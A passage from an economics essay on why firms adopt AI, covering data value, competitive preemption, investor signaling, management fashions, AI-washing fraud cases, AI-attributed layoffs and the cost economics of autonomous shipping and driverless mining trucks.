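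Google paid less than 2 cents per message, even if the messages accounted for the whole price. At that rate, an employee who sends 50 messages every working day produces about $200 worth of messages a year, less than the median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey planned to spend on AI per employee. A firm also has its emails whether or not it adopts AI. A healthy company might get a higher price than a bankrupt one, or might refuse to sell at all.

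Data is also harder to sell than its usefulness suggests, because the seller keeps a copy and can sell it again to the buyer's competitors. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, argue that even a monopolist can't charge monopoly prices for data, because the monopolist can't commit to limiting later sales. A firm that deploys AI to collect data will usually gain more by using the data than by selling it.

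### Too much data, too little use

For many purposes, most of the benefit comes from the first records. When a firm estimates an average, such as how often a type of freezer fails, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Going from 100 records to 400 halves the error. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 halves it again, but takes 100 times as many new records and, in absolute terms, reduces the error by only a tenth as much.

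Rare events are the main exception. Hagiu and Wright note that in software that prevents car crashes, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains, and that reaching it takes far more driving. A company that makes such systems therefore has good reason to put many cars on the road early, which is mostly not true of a company that sorts invoices.

Firms also never use much of what they record. In a 2020 survey commissioned by Seagate, which makes hard drives, they reported using only about a third of the data available to them. They may still have wanted the rest, since storage is cheap and a firm may keep records in case they become useful. But a firm that doesn't use most of its data probably doesn't buy an expensive system just to get more.

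There is little evidence that the loop protects firms in practice. ICLE, a think tank that often opposes antitrust intervention, says that few economic studies examine the effect and that Hagiu and Wright's work is theoretical. Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects do, such as those that arise when people join a messaging service because their friends use it.

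### Fear of losing data

The same records can make firms avoid AI. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. More than a third of those not using AI were worried about data privacy, security or confidentiality, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). About half said their work didn't lend itself to AI, and cost was among the least cited reasons for not using it.

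Most firms evidently adopted AI despite privacy concerns. The share of service firms using it rose from 40% to 61% in a year, and the share of manufacturers from 26% to 51%. Three-quarters of the service firms described their investment as minimal to modest, which can mean using free tools. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains that the companies behind the main chatbots collect users' conversations to improve their products, and that users have to opt out themselves. Some of the firms that spend the least on AI may therefore be sharing the most data with AI companies.

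Other organizations restrict which tools their staff may use. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through business or enterprise licenses that the university manages, unless they turn off AI training on a personal plan and get written approval first. Nvidia and Palantir reportedly limit their use of advanced AI models because they fear for their customers' intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. A firm that insists on a private system has to pay money for it instead of providing data, so a small labor saving is less likely to cover the cost.

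## The case that firms adopt because rivals and investors are watching

A firm can gain from a system that does little for its own work if the purchase changes how others act. A competitor may stay out of a market, a bank may think better of the managers, or shareholders may bid up the stock. Firms also buy technology because others in their industry have bought it. These motives look much the same from outside, with many firms adopting a technology within a few years and most unable to show a gain yet.

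### Keeping rivals out, learning, copying and signaling

Preemption means adopting early to keep a rival out. Suppose a town has room for one automated warehouse, which would earn its owner $1 million a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth $10 million on the day the warehouse opens. The equipment gets cheaper every year.

| Warehouse opens | Cost | Owner's gain in today's money |
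|---|---|---|
| Now | $12.0 million | −$2.0 million |
| In 1 year | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| In 2 years | $7.5 million | $2.1 million |
| In 3 years | $6.0 million | $3.0 million |
| In 4 years | $5.0 million | $3.4 million |
| In 5 years | $4.8 million | $3.2 million |

A company without rivals would wait four years. If two companies want the site, neither can wait that long, because the other would build a year sooner and take the market. One of them therefore builds after a year, and the race eliminates most of the $3.4 million.

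Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1981 that even identical firms may adopt at different times, because each adoption lowers the gain to the next firm. In her model, firms fix their dates in advance and the earliest adopter earns the most. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) let two firms watch and react to each other. Each then tries to adopt first, so the first adoption happens earlier, until the leader earns no more than the follower.

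A firm can also learn from others' choices. Suppose each firm in an industry runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each firm can see what earlier firms bought but not their trial results, and it follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two firms buy, the third should buy even if its own trial went badly, since two good trials outweigh one bad one. The fourth firm therefore learns nothing new from the third's purchase, so it buys too, as does every later firm. If the technology is useless, there is a 9% chance that the first two trials both mislead and the whole industry adopts it. Economists call this an informational cascade, and it is fragile because hundreds of purchases may rest on two trials.

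The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations unsure of what works copy those that look successful. Copying respected firms makes a firm look competent, so it gains legitimacy even if the technology doesn't work. According to *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, practices tend to spread this way when their gains are hard to quantify. For example, a company can hardly measure whether AI improved its strategy, though it can count the invoices a program processes.

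A firm may adopt AI to signal good prospects to investors. Suppose a company plans to raise $50 million by selling new shares, and an AI announcement lifts its share price by 4%. If the AI adds nothing to future profits, the buyers pay nearly $2 million more than the shares are worth, and the existing owners gain about that much. The private return is positive, but society loses whatever the system cost.

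| Reason for adopting | Timing | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a rival out | Early, while the technology is expensive, mostly in markets with few firms | A thin profit, because the race uses up the benefit of waiting |
| Learning from others' choices | A rush after a few visible adoptions, which bad news can stop suddenly | Good on average, but sometimes the whole industry is wrong |
| Copying for legitimacy | After respected firms have adopted | A better reputation, with little change in profit |
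| Signaling to investors | When investors are excited, or before the firm sells shares | A higher share price at the announcement, with little change in output |

Adopting AI early to preempt rivals makes little sense if they can rent the same software, but it makes more sense if the system takes years to build or needs a scarce site.

Surveys don't distinguish between these reasons. Chaloupka and colleagues find that European firms use AI more intensively when they think their peers are investing in it, which is consistent with all of them. The same pattern could also appear if AI became useful to a whole industry at once. Consultancies and software vendors ask executives about pressure from competitors, but they sell help with AI and tend to poll people they already know, so their percentages are weak evidence about firms in general.

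### Rivals that automate too much

High-frequency traders compete for a fixed prize, and their spending on speed mostly cancels out. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another way competition can push firms too far. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes ℓ from the industry's sales:

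ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

- w is the wage.
- η is the share of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits.
- λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.

Each further job is harder to automate than the last. The cost of fitting AI into the next job is k times the share the firm has already automated, so k is the cost for the very last job. The lost sales fall on all firms equally, so a firm that automates a job bears only ℓ/N. It therefore chooses

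automated share = (s − ℓ/N) / k

whereas the firms together would earn the most with

automated share = (s − ℓ) / k

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with AI that costs 30% of the wage and workers who spend half of their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost pay. With a wage of $100,000, the saving s is $70,000 and the lost spending ℓ is $35,000. Suppose also that k is $100,000.

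| Competing firms | Share of jobs automated | Gain in yearly profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,125 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1,164 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

When there are very many firms, the industry automates twice as many jobs as would be best for its owners, and its profits are no higher than before. As with the traders' faster links, each firm earns more by automating whatever the others do, so firms still do so even if they foresee the result or agree to hold back. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automated jobs equal to the loss that firms ignore solves the problem.

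The result depends heavily on λ. Few workers spend half their income on what their own industry makes. If they spend 1%, ℓ is only $700, and the firms would jointly choose to automate 69.3% of jobs instead of 70%. The larger effect makes sense only if the "industry" stands for a big part of the economy.

The basic model also assumes a large labor saving. Each firm automates because AI is much cheaper than a worker, and its rivals' choices don't affect its own. The model explains how the social return can fall below the private return, but not why firms adopt AI when labor savings are small. An extension in which AI also raises output comes closer to explaining that. Each firm expects to win customers by automating more than its rivals, but no firm gains market share when they all do it. Better AI increases the excess automation.

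### Management fashions

American companies rushed to adopt total quality management, a set of methods for reducing defects throughout a business, in the late 1980s. Self-managed teams and employee "empowerment" were also popular. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied what companies got from these methods. They counted the press articles that linked each of the 100 largest American industrial companies of 1995 to the methods. To identify companies that had actually changed how they worked, they used another team's interviews with managers, which found 36 companies with serious quality programs.

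Neither press attention in the early 1990s nor the quality programs predicted higher profitability by 1995. Both did predict a better reputation in *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey of executives, directors and financial analysts. Between 1991 and 1995, the scores of companies with quality programs rose about a third of a point relative to those of other companies of similar size, profitability and earlier reputation. The average score was 6.7. Press attention raised reputation beyond the effect of having a program.

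Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose more at companies that the press linked to fashionable methods, although long-term pay such as stock options did not. An executive can therefore have a good personal reason to follow a fashion even if it does nothing for shareholders.

The evidence that the methods impressed people is stronger than the evidence that they didn't raise profits. Staw and Epstein studied only 100 companies, and their estimate is so imprecise that a quality program could still lift an average company's profitability into roughly the top 30%. George Easton and Sherry Jarrell, who collected the interviews, studied 108 companies with quality programs and concluded that performance improved.

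The pattern is similar in information technology. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes Ping Wang's research on 109 large companies and eight business technologies that were fashionable at some point, such as data warehouses and customer-management software. When articles linking a company to a technology that was gaining popularity became 1% more frequent, the company's reputation score rose by 0.52% the next year, even if the company hadn't invested in the technology.

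If talking about AI is enough to earn a reputation for using it, a firm that wants only the reputation has no reason to pay for the technology itself. Imitation can explain a chatbot trial and a page in the annual report much better than it can explain a fleet of driverless trucks.

### Names, announcements and share prices

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied companies that took internet-style names in the late 1990s. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and it didn't fade in the following months.

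Similarly, in April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds said it would become NewBird AI and rent out computing power. It had no experience with AI or data centers, and it had recently agreed to a sale for $39 million, about 1% of its peak value. Its shares rose by about 600% that afternoon (Wahba, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, 2026). Shares of the social media company Myseum then rose by almost 150% after it added "AI" to its name (Kitco, *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years*, 2026).

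A failing company with a tiny market value has little to lose from such a gamble, and neither company had to use AI in its work to take its new name. Investors seem harder to impress when an established business announces an AI project. Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022) studied 119 announcements of AI investments by 62 listed companies between 2015 and 2019, and found that shares fell by about 1.8% on the day. Those announcements came before ChatGPT, so the reaction today may differ. According to CFO Dive, an analysis of 275 annual reports from American and European companies found that shares did better at companies with specific, quantified AI plans than at those that wrote vaguely about AI or ignored it. An AI startup did the analysis, and companies that are doing well may simply have more specifics to report.

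Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to separate real use from hype. They had a language model read what large American companies wrote about AI in their annual filings, where false statements can bring penalties, and score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI built into the whole business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of these companies were in the technology sector, and 18% of all companies showed no sign of using AI.

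Technology companies with higher scores also had higher market values relative to their assets. Companies in other industries showed no such link, although investors should be more surprised to see AI at a supermarket chain than at a software company. That counts against the idea that investors reward AI adoption in every industry. Among technology companies, high market values could also lead to higher scores, because a highly valued company can raise money for AI cheaply.

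### False AI claims

Some companies have allegedly paid people to do work that they credited to AI. Albert Saniger's company Nate offered an app that completed online purchases, and he raised more than $40 million by describing it as AI that worked without human help. American prosecutors say that contractors in the Philippines and later Romania placed the orders, and that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero". Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In *The First Real Test*, a 2026 review of the case, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that it was the first of its kind heading for trial instead of a settlement.

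Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice. According to the SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, Presto said its own AI product removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed a person to step in. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no civil penalty.

In other cases, companies invented their AI's results or hardly used the AI. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively after the SEC found they had advertised AI-driven forecasts they couldn't provide. The former head of Kubient, an advertising company that went public on the strength of fabricated results for its fraud-detecting AI, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Shareholders also sue over AI claims. Quinn Emanuel cites 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in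 2025. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement chief said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

These cases are evidence that some executives thought an AI label was worth breaking the law for, but they are poor evidence of why companies adopt AI, because most defendants sold AI products and prosecutors pursue only the clearest lies. A company that installs a real system mainly to please shareholders breaks no law, so no prosecution would expose its motive.

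### Layoffs attributed to AI

A company can also credit AI with labor savings that came from somewhere else. Executives who blame AI for job cuts sound forward-looking and avoid admitting to problems such as falling sales or overhiring.

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers and tracks job cuts, counted 55,000 American layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, or 5% of all the layoffs it recorded. In early 2026, employers attributed 12,304 cuts to AI, or 8% of the total. Schatsky (2026), in *The AI Value Levers*, points out that most of the 2025 cuts were in the technology industry, which may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Challenger's figures rely on employers' stated reasons, so they would include layoffs at a company that overhired in 2021 and blamed AI in 2025.

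A firm's reasons for cutting jobs can be unclear. In October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a memo that stressed how AI was transforming business. Two days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture and to layers of management that had built up as the company grew.

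The payments company Block cut about 4,000 people, nearly half of its staff, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that he could cut jobs gradually "as this shift plays out" or act at once. Schatsky calls these layoffs clearly anticipatory. The layoffs fit the labor-cost view, since a firm can act on savings it expects, but they don't show that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people.

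Executives describe AI's effects differently when investors can't identify them. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, the great majority reported no effect on employment. Part of the gap between the survey and public layoff announcements exists because large technology companies dominate the announcements, while most firms in the survey are much smaller. Comparing what the same company tells a statistical agency and its shareholders would show how much of the rest is signaling.

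Challenger's count can also miss real savings, because a firm that stops replacing people who leave makes no announcement. The published figures could therefore overstate AI's effect at companies that want attention and understate it at others.

### Fashion or patience

A sensible investor in a slow-maturing technology would also adopt it before returns show. New systems often hurt a firm's results at first, because staff have to learn them and managers have to reorganize the work around them. Economists call the dip and later rise a J-curve. Yu and colleagues found this shape in profit margins when they compared large American companies at different stages of AI use, from none to deep, but they found no link between AI use and revenue per employee. Because the comparison was between companies, it doesn't prove that any one company goes through the dip and comes out ahead.

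Wang's full paper found that companies that invested in earlier information technology fashions performed worse in the short term but better in the long term, while companies that were only mentioned alongside those fashions in the press saw no improvement. In his theory of management fashion, Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that could solve real problems.

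Even a technology that fails at most firms can be worth trying. Suppose a system loses a firm $100,000 in its first year and has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it earns $150,000 in each of the next four years, which is worth about $475,000 at an interest rate of 10%. The expected earnings are 30% of that, or about $143,000, which is more than the $100,000 loss, so the firm should adopt. If 100 such firms adopt, about 70 will truthfully report that they got no return.

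If the 70 firms are patient investors, they should drop the system after that first year, once they know it doesn't work. A firm that adopted to keep up with others would keep it for as long as its rivals kept theirs, and one that adopted to impress investors would keep it until investors lost interest. A good study would track firms' renewals and cancellations alongside their own measured results and their rivals' choices.

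In a 2025 commercial survey by S&P Global, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects before putting them into regular use, up from 17% a year earlier. The figure doesn't show whether firms drop systems they have already adopted.

Renewals of cheap software would be hard to interpret, because firms may not bother to review a subscription that costs a few hundred dollars per employee. AI's rapid progress also complicates the test. A firm may sensibly keep paying for a tool that fails today if it expects next year's version to work, and from outside that looks like following the crowd. But a firm waiting for a better version would test each new one on its own work, which a firm that only wanted to be seen using AI would have little reason to do.

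If firms adopt AI to signal to investors, listed companies should adopt more of it than private companies of the same size in the same industry, which have no share price to lift. The difference should be largest just before listed companies sell shares. Researchers would have to allow for listed companies' easier access to money, which could produce the same gap.

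## What happens when the crew must stay: AI in shipping

Unlike a mine, which can stop hiring drivers once it buys driverless trucks, a shipowner who buys navigation software usually can't send the crew home. The ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, requires a minimum number of people on board. If firms bought AI only to save wages, shipowners would have little use for it until that rule changed.

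It is hard to tell how many shipowners have bought AI navigation aids even though the crew must stay. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls the number of crewless and remotely operated ships "limited" in *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), but gives no figure for crewed ships that use AI navigation aids. The main studies of what automation would cost shipowners don't give one either. They can only show what an owner would gain from automating each job.

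### Eleven people on a container ship

Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (2021), in *A task-based analysis of the economic viability…*, studied a ship that carries up to 750 standard containers between Belfast and Antwerp with a crew of 11. Employing two full crews, so that people can take leave, costs the owner €1,173,600 a year. Kooij and colleagues divided the work into groups of tasks and calculated which crew members the ship would still need as the owner replaced each group.

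| Work that the crew no longer does | Crew left | Crew costs saved a year | Share of crew costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in open water | 9 | €67,200 | 5.7% |
| Also mooring, deck maintenance, port supervision, paperwork and securing cargo | 3 | €566,400 | 48.3% |
| Also navigation near shore and supervising refueling | 2 | €782,400 | 66.6% |
| Also engine maintenance | 0 | €1,173,600 | 100% |

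Automating open-water navigation comes closest to AI, since the software has to recognize other vessels and decide how to avoid them. It also saves the least, because a ship needs enough people for its busiest period. This ship needs 11 people while sailing and nine while it arrives, leaves or handles cargo. Navigation software cuts the number needed at sea to eight, but the ship still needs nine in port, so the crew shrinks by only two. The €67,200 saving equals the cost of two deck boys, the lowest-paid crew members, on both crews. The officers who used to steer stay on because the ship needs them in port.

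The saving is about 1% of what the ship costs to own and run, but the software is cheap too. Kooij and colleagues assume it costs €80,000 and lasts five years. Including interest, maintenance and insurance at their rates, that is about €22,000 a year, a third of the wages saved. They took the price from a project in which ships automatically follow a lead ship, which may be easier than crossing a busy sea alone. Still, the owner would break even at a price of €352,000, counting the savings on food and other supplies for two people. The labor saving covers the cost by itself, so it isn't small under the adoption rule.

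Most of the crew's cost comes from physical work such as tying up the ship, painting it and watching the cargo. Moving this work ashore saves another €499,200 a year in crew costs, but the owner must then pay others about €341,000 to €514,000 a year to do it. In the Netherlands, a low-skilled worker on shore costs 59% more than one on the ship, and keeping one post filled day and night takes 5.7 full-time workers. In the worst case that Kooij and colleagues considered, a 2% rise in the cost of the replacements would eliminate the gain.

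Replacing the captain is no more attractive. Employing a captain on both crews costs €216,000 a year. The replacement, a control center on land and a better navigation system, costs €138,300 to €231,400 per ship, even if 30 ships share the center.

The last two people on board are engineers who look after the diesel engine. The owner could do without them by installing fuel cells, which have few moving parts but cost about ten times as much as the engine. The ship would then cost at least €8.1 million a year, compared with €6.7 million for the crewed ship. The increase is 21% in the paper's cost table but 12.2% in its conclusion. If hydrogen were expensive, the ship would cost more than twice as much as it does now. Three diesel generators would be cheap enough to make the crewless ship worthwhile, and the ship could still reach safety if one failed.

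All of this assumes Dutch wages. An Algerian crew costs less than a fifth as much, and Kooij and colleagues conclude that with such a crew none of these changes would pay for itself. Many ships register in countries that let owners hire cheap crews, so the owners of much of the world's fleet have little to gain from cutting crew. That fits the labor view, which predicts that automation will come first to European coastal routes.

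### An unmanned bulk carrier

From 2012 to 2015, the European Union helped fund MUNIN, a study of an unmanned ship that would carry dry bulk cargo across oceans. The ship would sail itself only in the open sea. Operators on land would monitor it, and a crew would still board for the approach to port, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research website.

In *Quantitative assessment*, Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015) compared the costs of this ship and an ordinary one over 25 years. The table gives their estimates in today's money. The value of the fuel saving is the difference between their results with and without that saving.

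| Change compared with an ordinary ship | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Crew costs saved | +10.5 |
| Control center and other services on land | −2.8 |
| Extra cost of port calls | −3.2 |
| Higher price of the ship | −3.4 |
| **Result from removing the crew alone** | **+1.1** |
| Fuel saved by redesigning the ship | +5.9 |
| **Result with the redesign** | **+7.0** |

An unmanned ship needs no cabins, galley or high bridge. It is therefore lighter, meets less wind resistance and uses less electricity.

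The $1.1 million from removing the crew is too small to rely on. Kretschmann and colleagues assume that the unmanned ship costs 10% more to build. If it cost 14% more, the crew savings would no longer cover the extra expense. They conclude that cutting crew costs alone will most likely not justify a fully autonomous ship. With the fuel savings included, the ship could cost almost 30% more to build and still break even.

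### How a change of fuel reverses the result

Most large ships burn heavy fuel oil, which is so thick that the crew has to heat and purify it on board. The MUNIN engineers found this hard to automate and wanted the unmanned ship to burn marine diesel, a cleaner and more expensive fuel.

If the unmanned ship burns diesel while its competitors burn heavy fuel oil, the $7 million gain becomes a loss of $29.7 million. Fuel typically makes up 50% to 70% of the cost of owning and running a ship, so a higher fuel price easily outweighs the wages of 20 people. To break even, the unmanned ship would need to be another 27% more fuel-efficient, or diesel would have to cost only about 12% more than heavy fuel oil. If both ships burn diesel, the unmanned ship gains $8.5 million, slightly more than before, because each ton of fuel it saves is worth more.

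Rules on fuel can therefore decide whether removing the crew pays, and those rules are unsettled. IMO talks on greenhouse gases ended on December 4, 2026, without agreement on final measures (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Under the outline governments are discussing, new rules would enter into force in 2029. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose a mandatory carbon price, which the European Union supports.

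Published estimates of the saving from the MUNIN ship include both $7 million and $4.3 million. The larger number comes from the 2015 report. Kretschmann, Burmeister and Jahn (2016) gave the smaller one in *Unmanned autonomous ships*, and Kretschmann, Burmeister and Jahn (2017) repeated it in a journal article. Their summaries don't explain the revision, but a change in a single assumption could produce it. In the 2015 report, the saving falls from $7 million to $3.6 million if the unmanned ship costs 20% more to build instead of 10%. The two figures are best read as the same result under somewhat different assumptions, and both depend on redesigning the ship.

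According to the article, this saving would also lower the freight rate that an unmanned ship's owner needs to break even by 3.4%. *Unmanned ships are coming* (Matthews, 2017) reports that with refined fuel, the cost of carrying freight would instead rise by as much as 14.8%.

### Converting an old ship or designing a new one

*A framework for the economic-environmental feasibility assessment of short-sea shipping autonomous vessels* (Dantas and Theotokatos, 2023) examines whether an owner has to redesign a ship to gain from removing its crew. The paper studies a seven-crew cargo ship that delivers feed to fish farms along the Norwegian coast. One version keeps the old hull and living quarters and adds new equipment, and the other is a new ship without living quarters.

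| Change compared with the crewed ship | Converted ship | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | +8% to +17% | +3% to +14% |
| Yearly operating costs, including crew | −12% to −34% | −13% to −35% |
| Fuel and other voyage costs | −4% | −8% to −11% |
| Total cost over 25 years | −0.5% to −12% | −3.3% to −16% |
| Total cost if the ship also sails more slowly | −7.4% to −22% | −10% to −25% |

Conversion alone pays off for this small ship, though barely in the worst case. The crew accounts for about half of its operating costs, and the redesign lowers the total by only another three to five percentage points. On the MUNIN ship, which is far larger and burns much more fuel, the redesign provided most of the gain.

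Slower sailing can save more than the redesign does. The ship spends about 29% of its time stopped for reasons unrelated to loading, unloading or sailing. Dantas and Theotokatos assume that an unmanned ship could spend half of that time sailing and cover the same distance at lower speed, which cuts fuel and other voyage costs by 28% to 33%. But the ship spends about half of its idle time waiting for supplies at the feed factory. A crewed ship could avoid some of that wait with better planning, so part of the fuel saving doesn't depend on removing the crew.

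The estimates are optimistic in other ways. They assume the technology already works and has safety approval, leave out the cost of certification, and include a carbon dioxide tax that many ships elsewhere don't pay. Insurance costs are also very uncertain. For the converted ship, they fall by 19% in the best case and rise by 46% in the worst, which explains about half of the difference between the two estimates of operating costs. *Costs and Benefits of Autonomous Shipping* (2021), a review of 19 publications, also found great uncertainty about insurance, and it found only six publications that covered costs in detail.

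Savings also depend on how many ships share a control center. *Study on the Economic Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Küchle, Burmeister and Pache, 2022) estimated that an unmanned bulk carrier in the Baltic would save $7.16 million over its life if a large center watched many ships with few staff, but $3.1 million if a small center steered each ship directly. With a center for a single ship, it would save only about $500,000. The first owners to try the technology would therefore save the least labor.

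### What the new code allows

In May 2026, the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the MASS Code (short for "maritime autonomous surface ships"). The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but countries don't have to apply it. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, calls the 2032 date the earliest possible in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) and adds that the IMO may revisit it.

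The code also covers a crewed ship on which software performs a single function, such as steering in open water. A human master, the legal captain, is always responsible for the ship, even when working from an office on land. The master must also be able to step in, which Morgan calls "a hard condition" (*IMO Adopts MASS Code*, 2026). The flag state must certify the control center.

The law may still require people on board. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) analyzes an advanced draft that required both human oversight and a minimum safe crew. Friedman points out that these requirements seem to contradict the draft's definition of an autonomous ship, whose systems work without human help.

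Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry's attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, another classification society.

A crew requirement costs the owner more than wages. If the flag state requires even two engineers, the ship still needs cabins, a galley, ventilation and lifeboats, so the owner can't build a lighter ship without them. In the MUNIN figures, the owner would give up $5.9 million in fuel savings, while the net gain from removing the crew is only $1.1 million.

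Uncertainty about future rules can also delay investment. Morgan notes that a ship ordered in 2026 may still be working in the 2050s. An owner who orders one without living quarters is assuming that the binding code will allow it. If the code doesn't, the ship may be hard to use or sell. Küchle and colleagues named the lack of clear rules as the main reason for the lasting uncertainty about autonomous ships. The voluntary code reduces that uncertainty but doesn't settle whether crews can leave.

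### When software pays with everyone on board

An owner who must keep a full crew may still have a reason to buy AI. Suppose the flag state requires the Belfast–Antwerp ship to keep all 11 people. The navigation software then saves no wages and still costs about €22,000 a year. But the ship burns €3.27 million of fuel a year, so the software would pay for itself if steadier steering or better routes cut fuel use by 0.7%. The cost studies don't measure how much fuel such software saves on a crewed ship, so it is uncertain whether owners can count on even that much.

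The MUNIN project also considered leaving the bridge empty at night while people on land kept watch. The ship would need two officers instead of four, which would save about $112,000 a year, and the watch on land would cost $31,000 a year. Kretschmann and colleagues calculate that this would justify spending up to $859,000 on the navigation system over 25 years, including maintenance. Their estimate is more generous than Kooij and colleagues' estimate, partly because they assume that two officers can leave and don't check what the ship needs in port. If the law required all four officers to stay, fewer accidents, lower fuel use or some other gain would have to justify the whole $859,000.

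Officers may also be scarce. Kooij and colleagues cite an industry forecast of a serious shortage by 2025, and Dantas and Theotokatos report that 28.7% of Japan's seafarers are close to retirement. An owner who can't fill a post might value software that shortens the officers' watches even if it doesn't reduce the crew, because rested officers may be less likely to quit.

### Which motives fit

Saving fuel is the explanation that best fits these studies. Fuel is the largest cost on most ships, and a change in fuel costs can turn a gain into a loss even if wages stay the same. Ship redesign matters mainly because it saves fuel. Labor costs matter too, especially on small ships with well-paid crews, but much of the saving goes to paying the people on land who take over the work.

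Extra machine hours explain little about why shipping firms adopt AI. A truck stops when its driver takes a break, but a ship's crew lives on board and takes turns on watch, so the ship already sails day and night. The fish-feed ship would use its extra hours to sail more slowly, the opposite of what the trading firms wanted.

The record contains no evidence that owners automate to escape blame. The code keeps a named person responsible, and the owner has to pay for the center where that person works. A master on land who watches a ship through a screen could still end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, blamed for a system they barely controlled, but that would be a consequence of the code.

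Better data is a slightly better supported reason to adopt autonomous ships. Küchle and colleagues argue that an autonomous ship would produce constant, reliable information about its position and arrival time, so customers could hold less stock. In their example, halving the variation in delivery times cuts the yearly cost of holding stock by 17.5%. But that saving goes to the customer, and the shipowner gains only if the customer pays more or ships more. A crewed ship could also send much of the same information.

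Some owners may want publicity or experience. The *Yara Birkeland*, a small battery-powered container ship that a Norwegian fertilizer company ordered for autonomous use, had cost an estimated €30 million by 2019, about five times as much as an ordinary ship of its size. At 5% interest, the extra €24 million costs €1.2 million a year, slightly more than the crew of the much larger ship on the Belfast–Antwerp route, so saving wages can't justify the price. Much of the extra money went into the batteries, though, so the company may have cared more about emissions than about autonomy.

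## Does a safety benefit change what firms adopt?

Firms that automate dangerous work often give safety as a reason. Accidents are costly, so a firm may gain by taking people out of danger. But it may instead automate to save on wages, machine hours or fuel, and mention safety afterward because it sounds better. If accident costs drive adoption, firms should automate the most dangerous jobs first, even where output hardly changes. If safety is a by-product, they should automate the jobs with the largest other gains and leave some very dangerous ones to people.

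Managers' own answers can't settle whether a safety benefit changes what firms adopt. An Australian survey asked more than 110 managers and other decision-makers at over 90 mines to rank safety, productivity and lower costs as reasons for investing in technology, and safety came first. But the question covered all technology, and only 19% of those surveyed already used autonomous vehicles. Few managers would tell a researcher that they put costs ahead of safety. David Kurtz of GlobalData told Mining Technology that falling commodity prices had led mining companies to look at autonomous mining as a way to cut costs. An executive at the mining company BHP, quoted by the trade journal AMSJ, said that the company's driverless trucks haul ore for 20% less than its regional average, and that automating more of the fleet would improve safety.

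### What one mine's records show

The best-documented safety benefit comes from driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines 998 truck incidents at a mine in Western Australia during financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was replacing its drivers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

The paper reports that trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11% fewer. The rate for all the mine's trucks fell much more, by 91%, from about 590 in the first year to 51 in the last. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite the 91% drop, as do Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*.

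The published numbers don't fit together. The average rate for all trucks over the whole period was 921, but the worst single year had a rate of 858, and an average can't be higher than the worst year. In principle, the gap between the two kinds of truck could be small while the mine's overall rate fell steeply, if both kinds became much safer over time.

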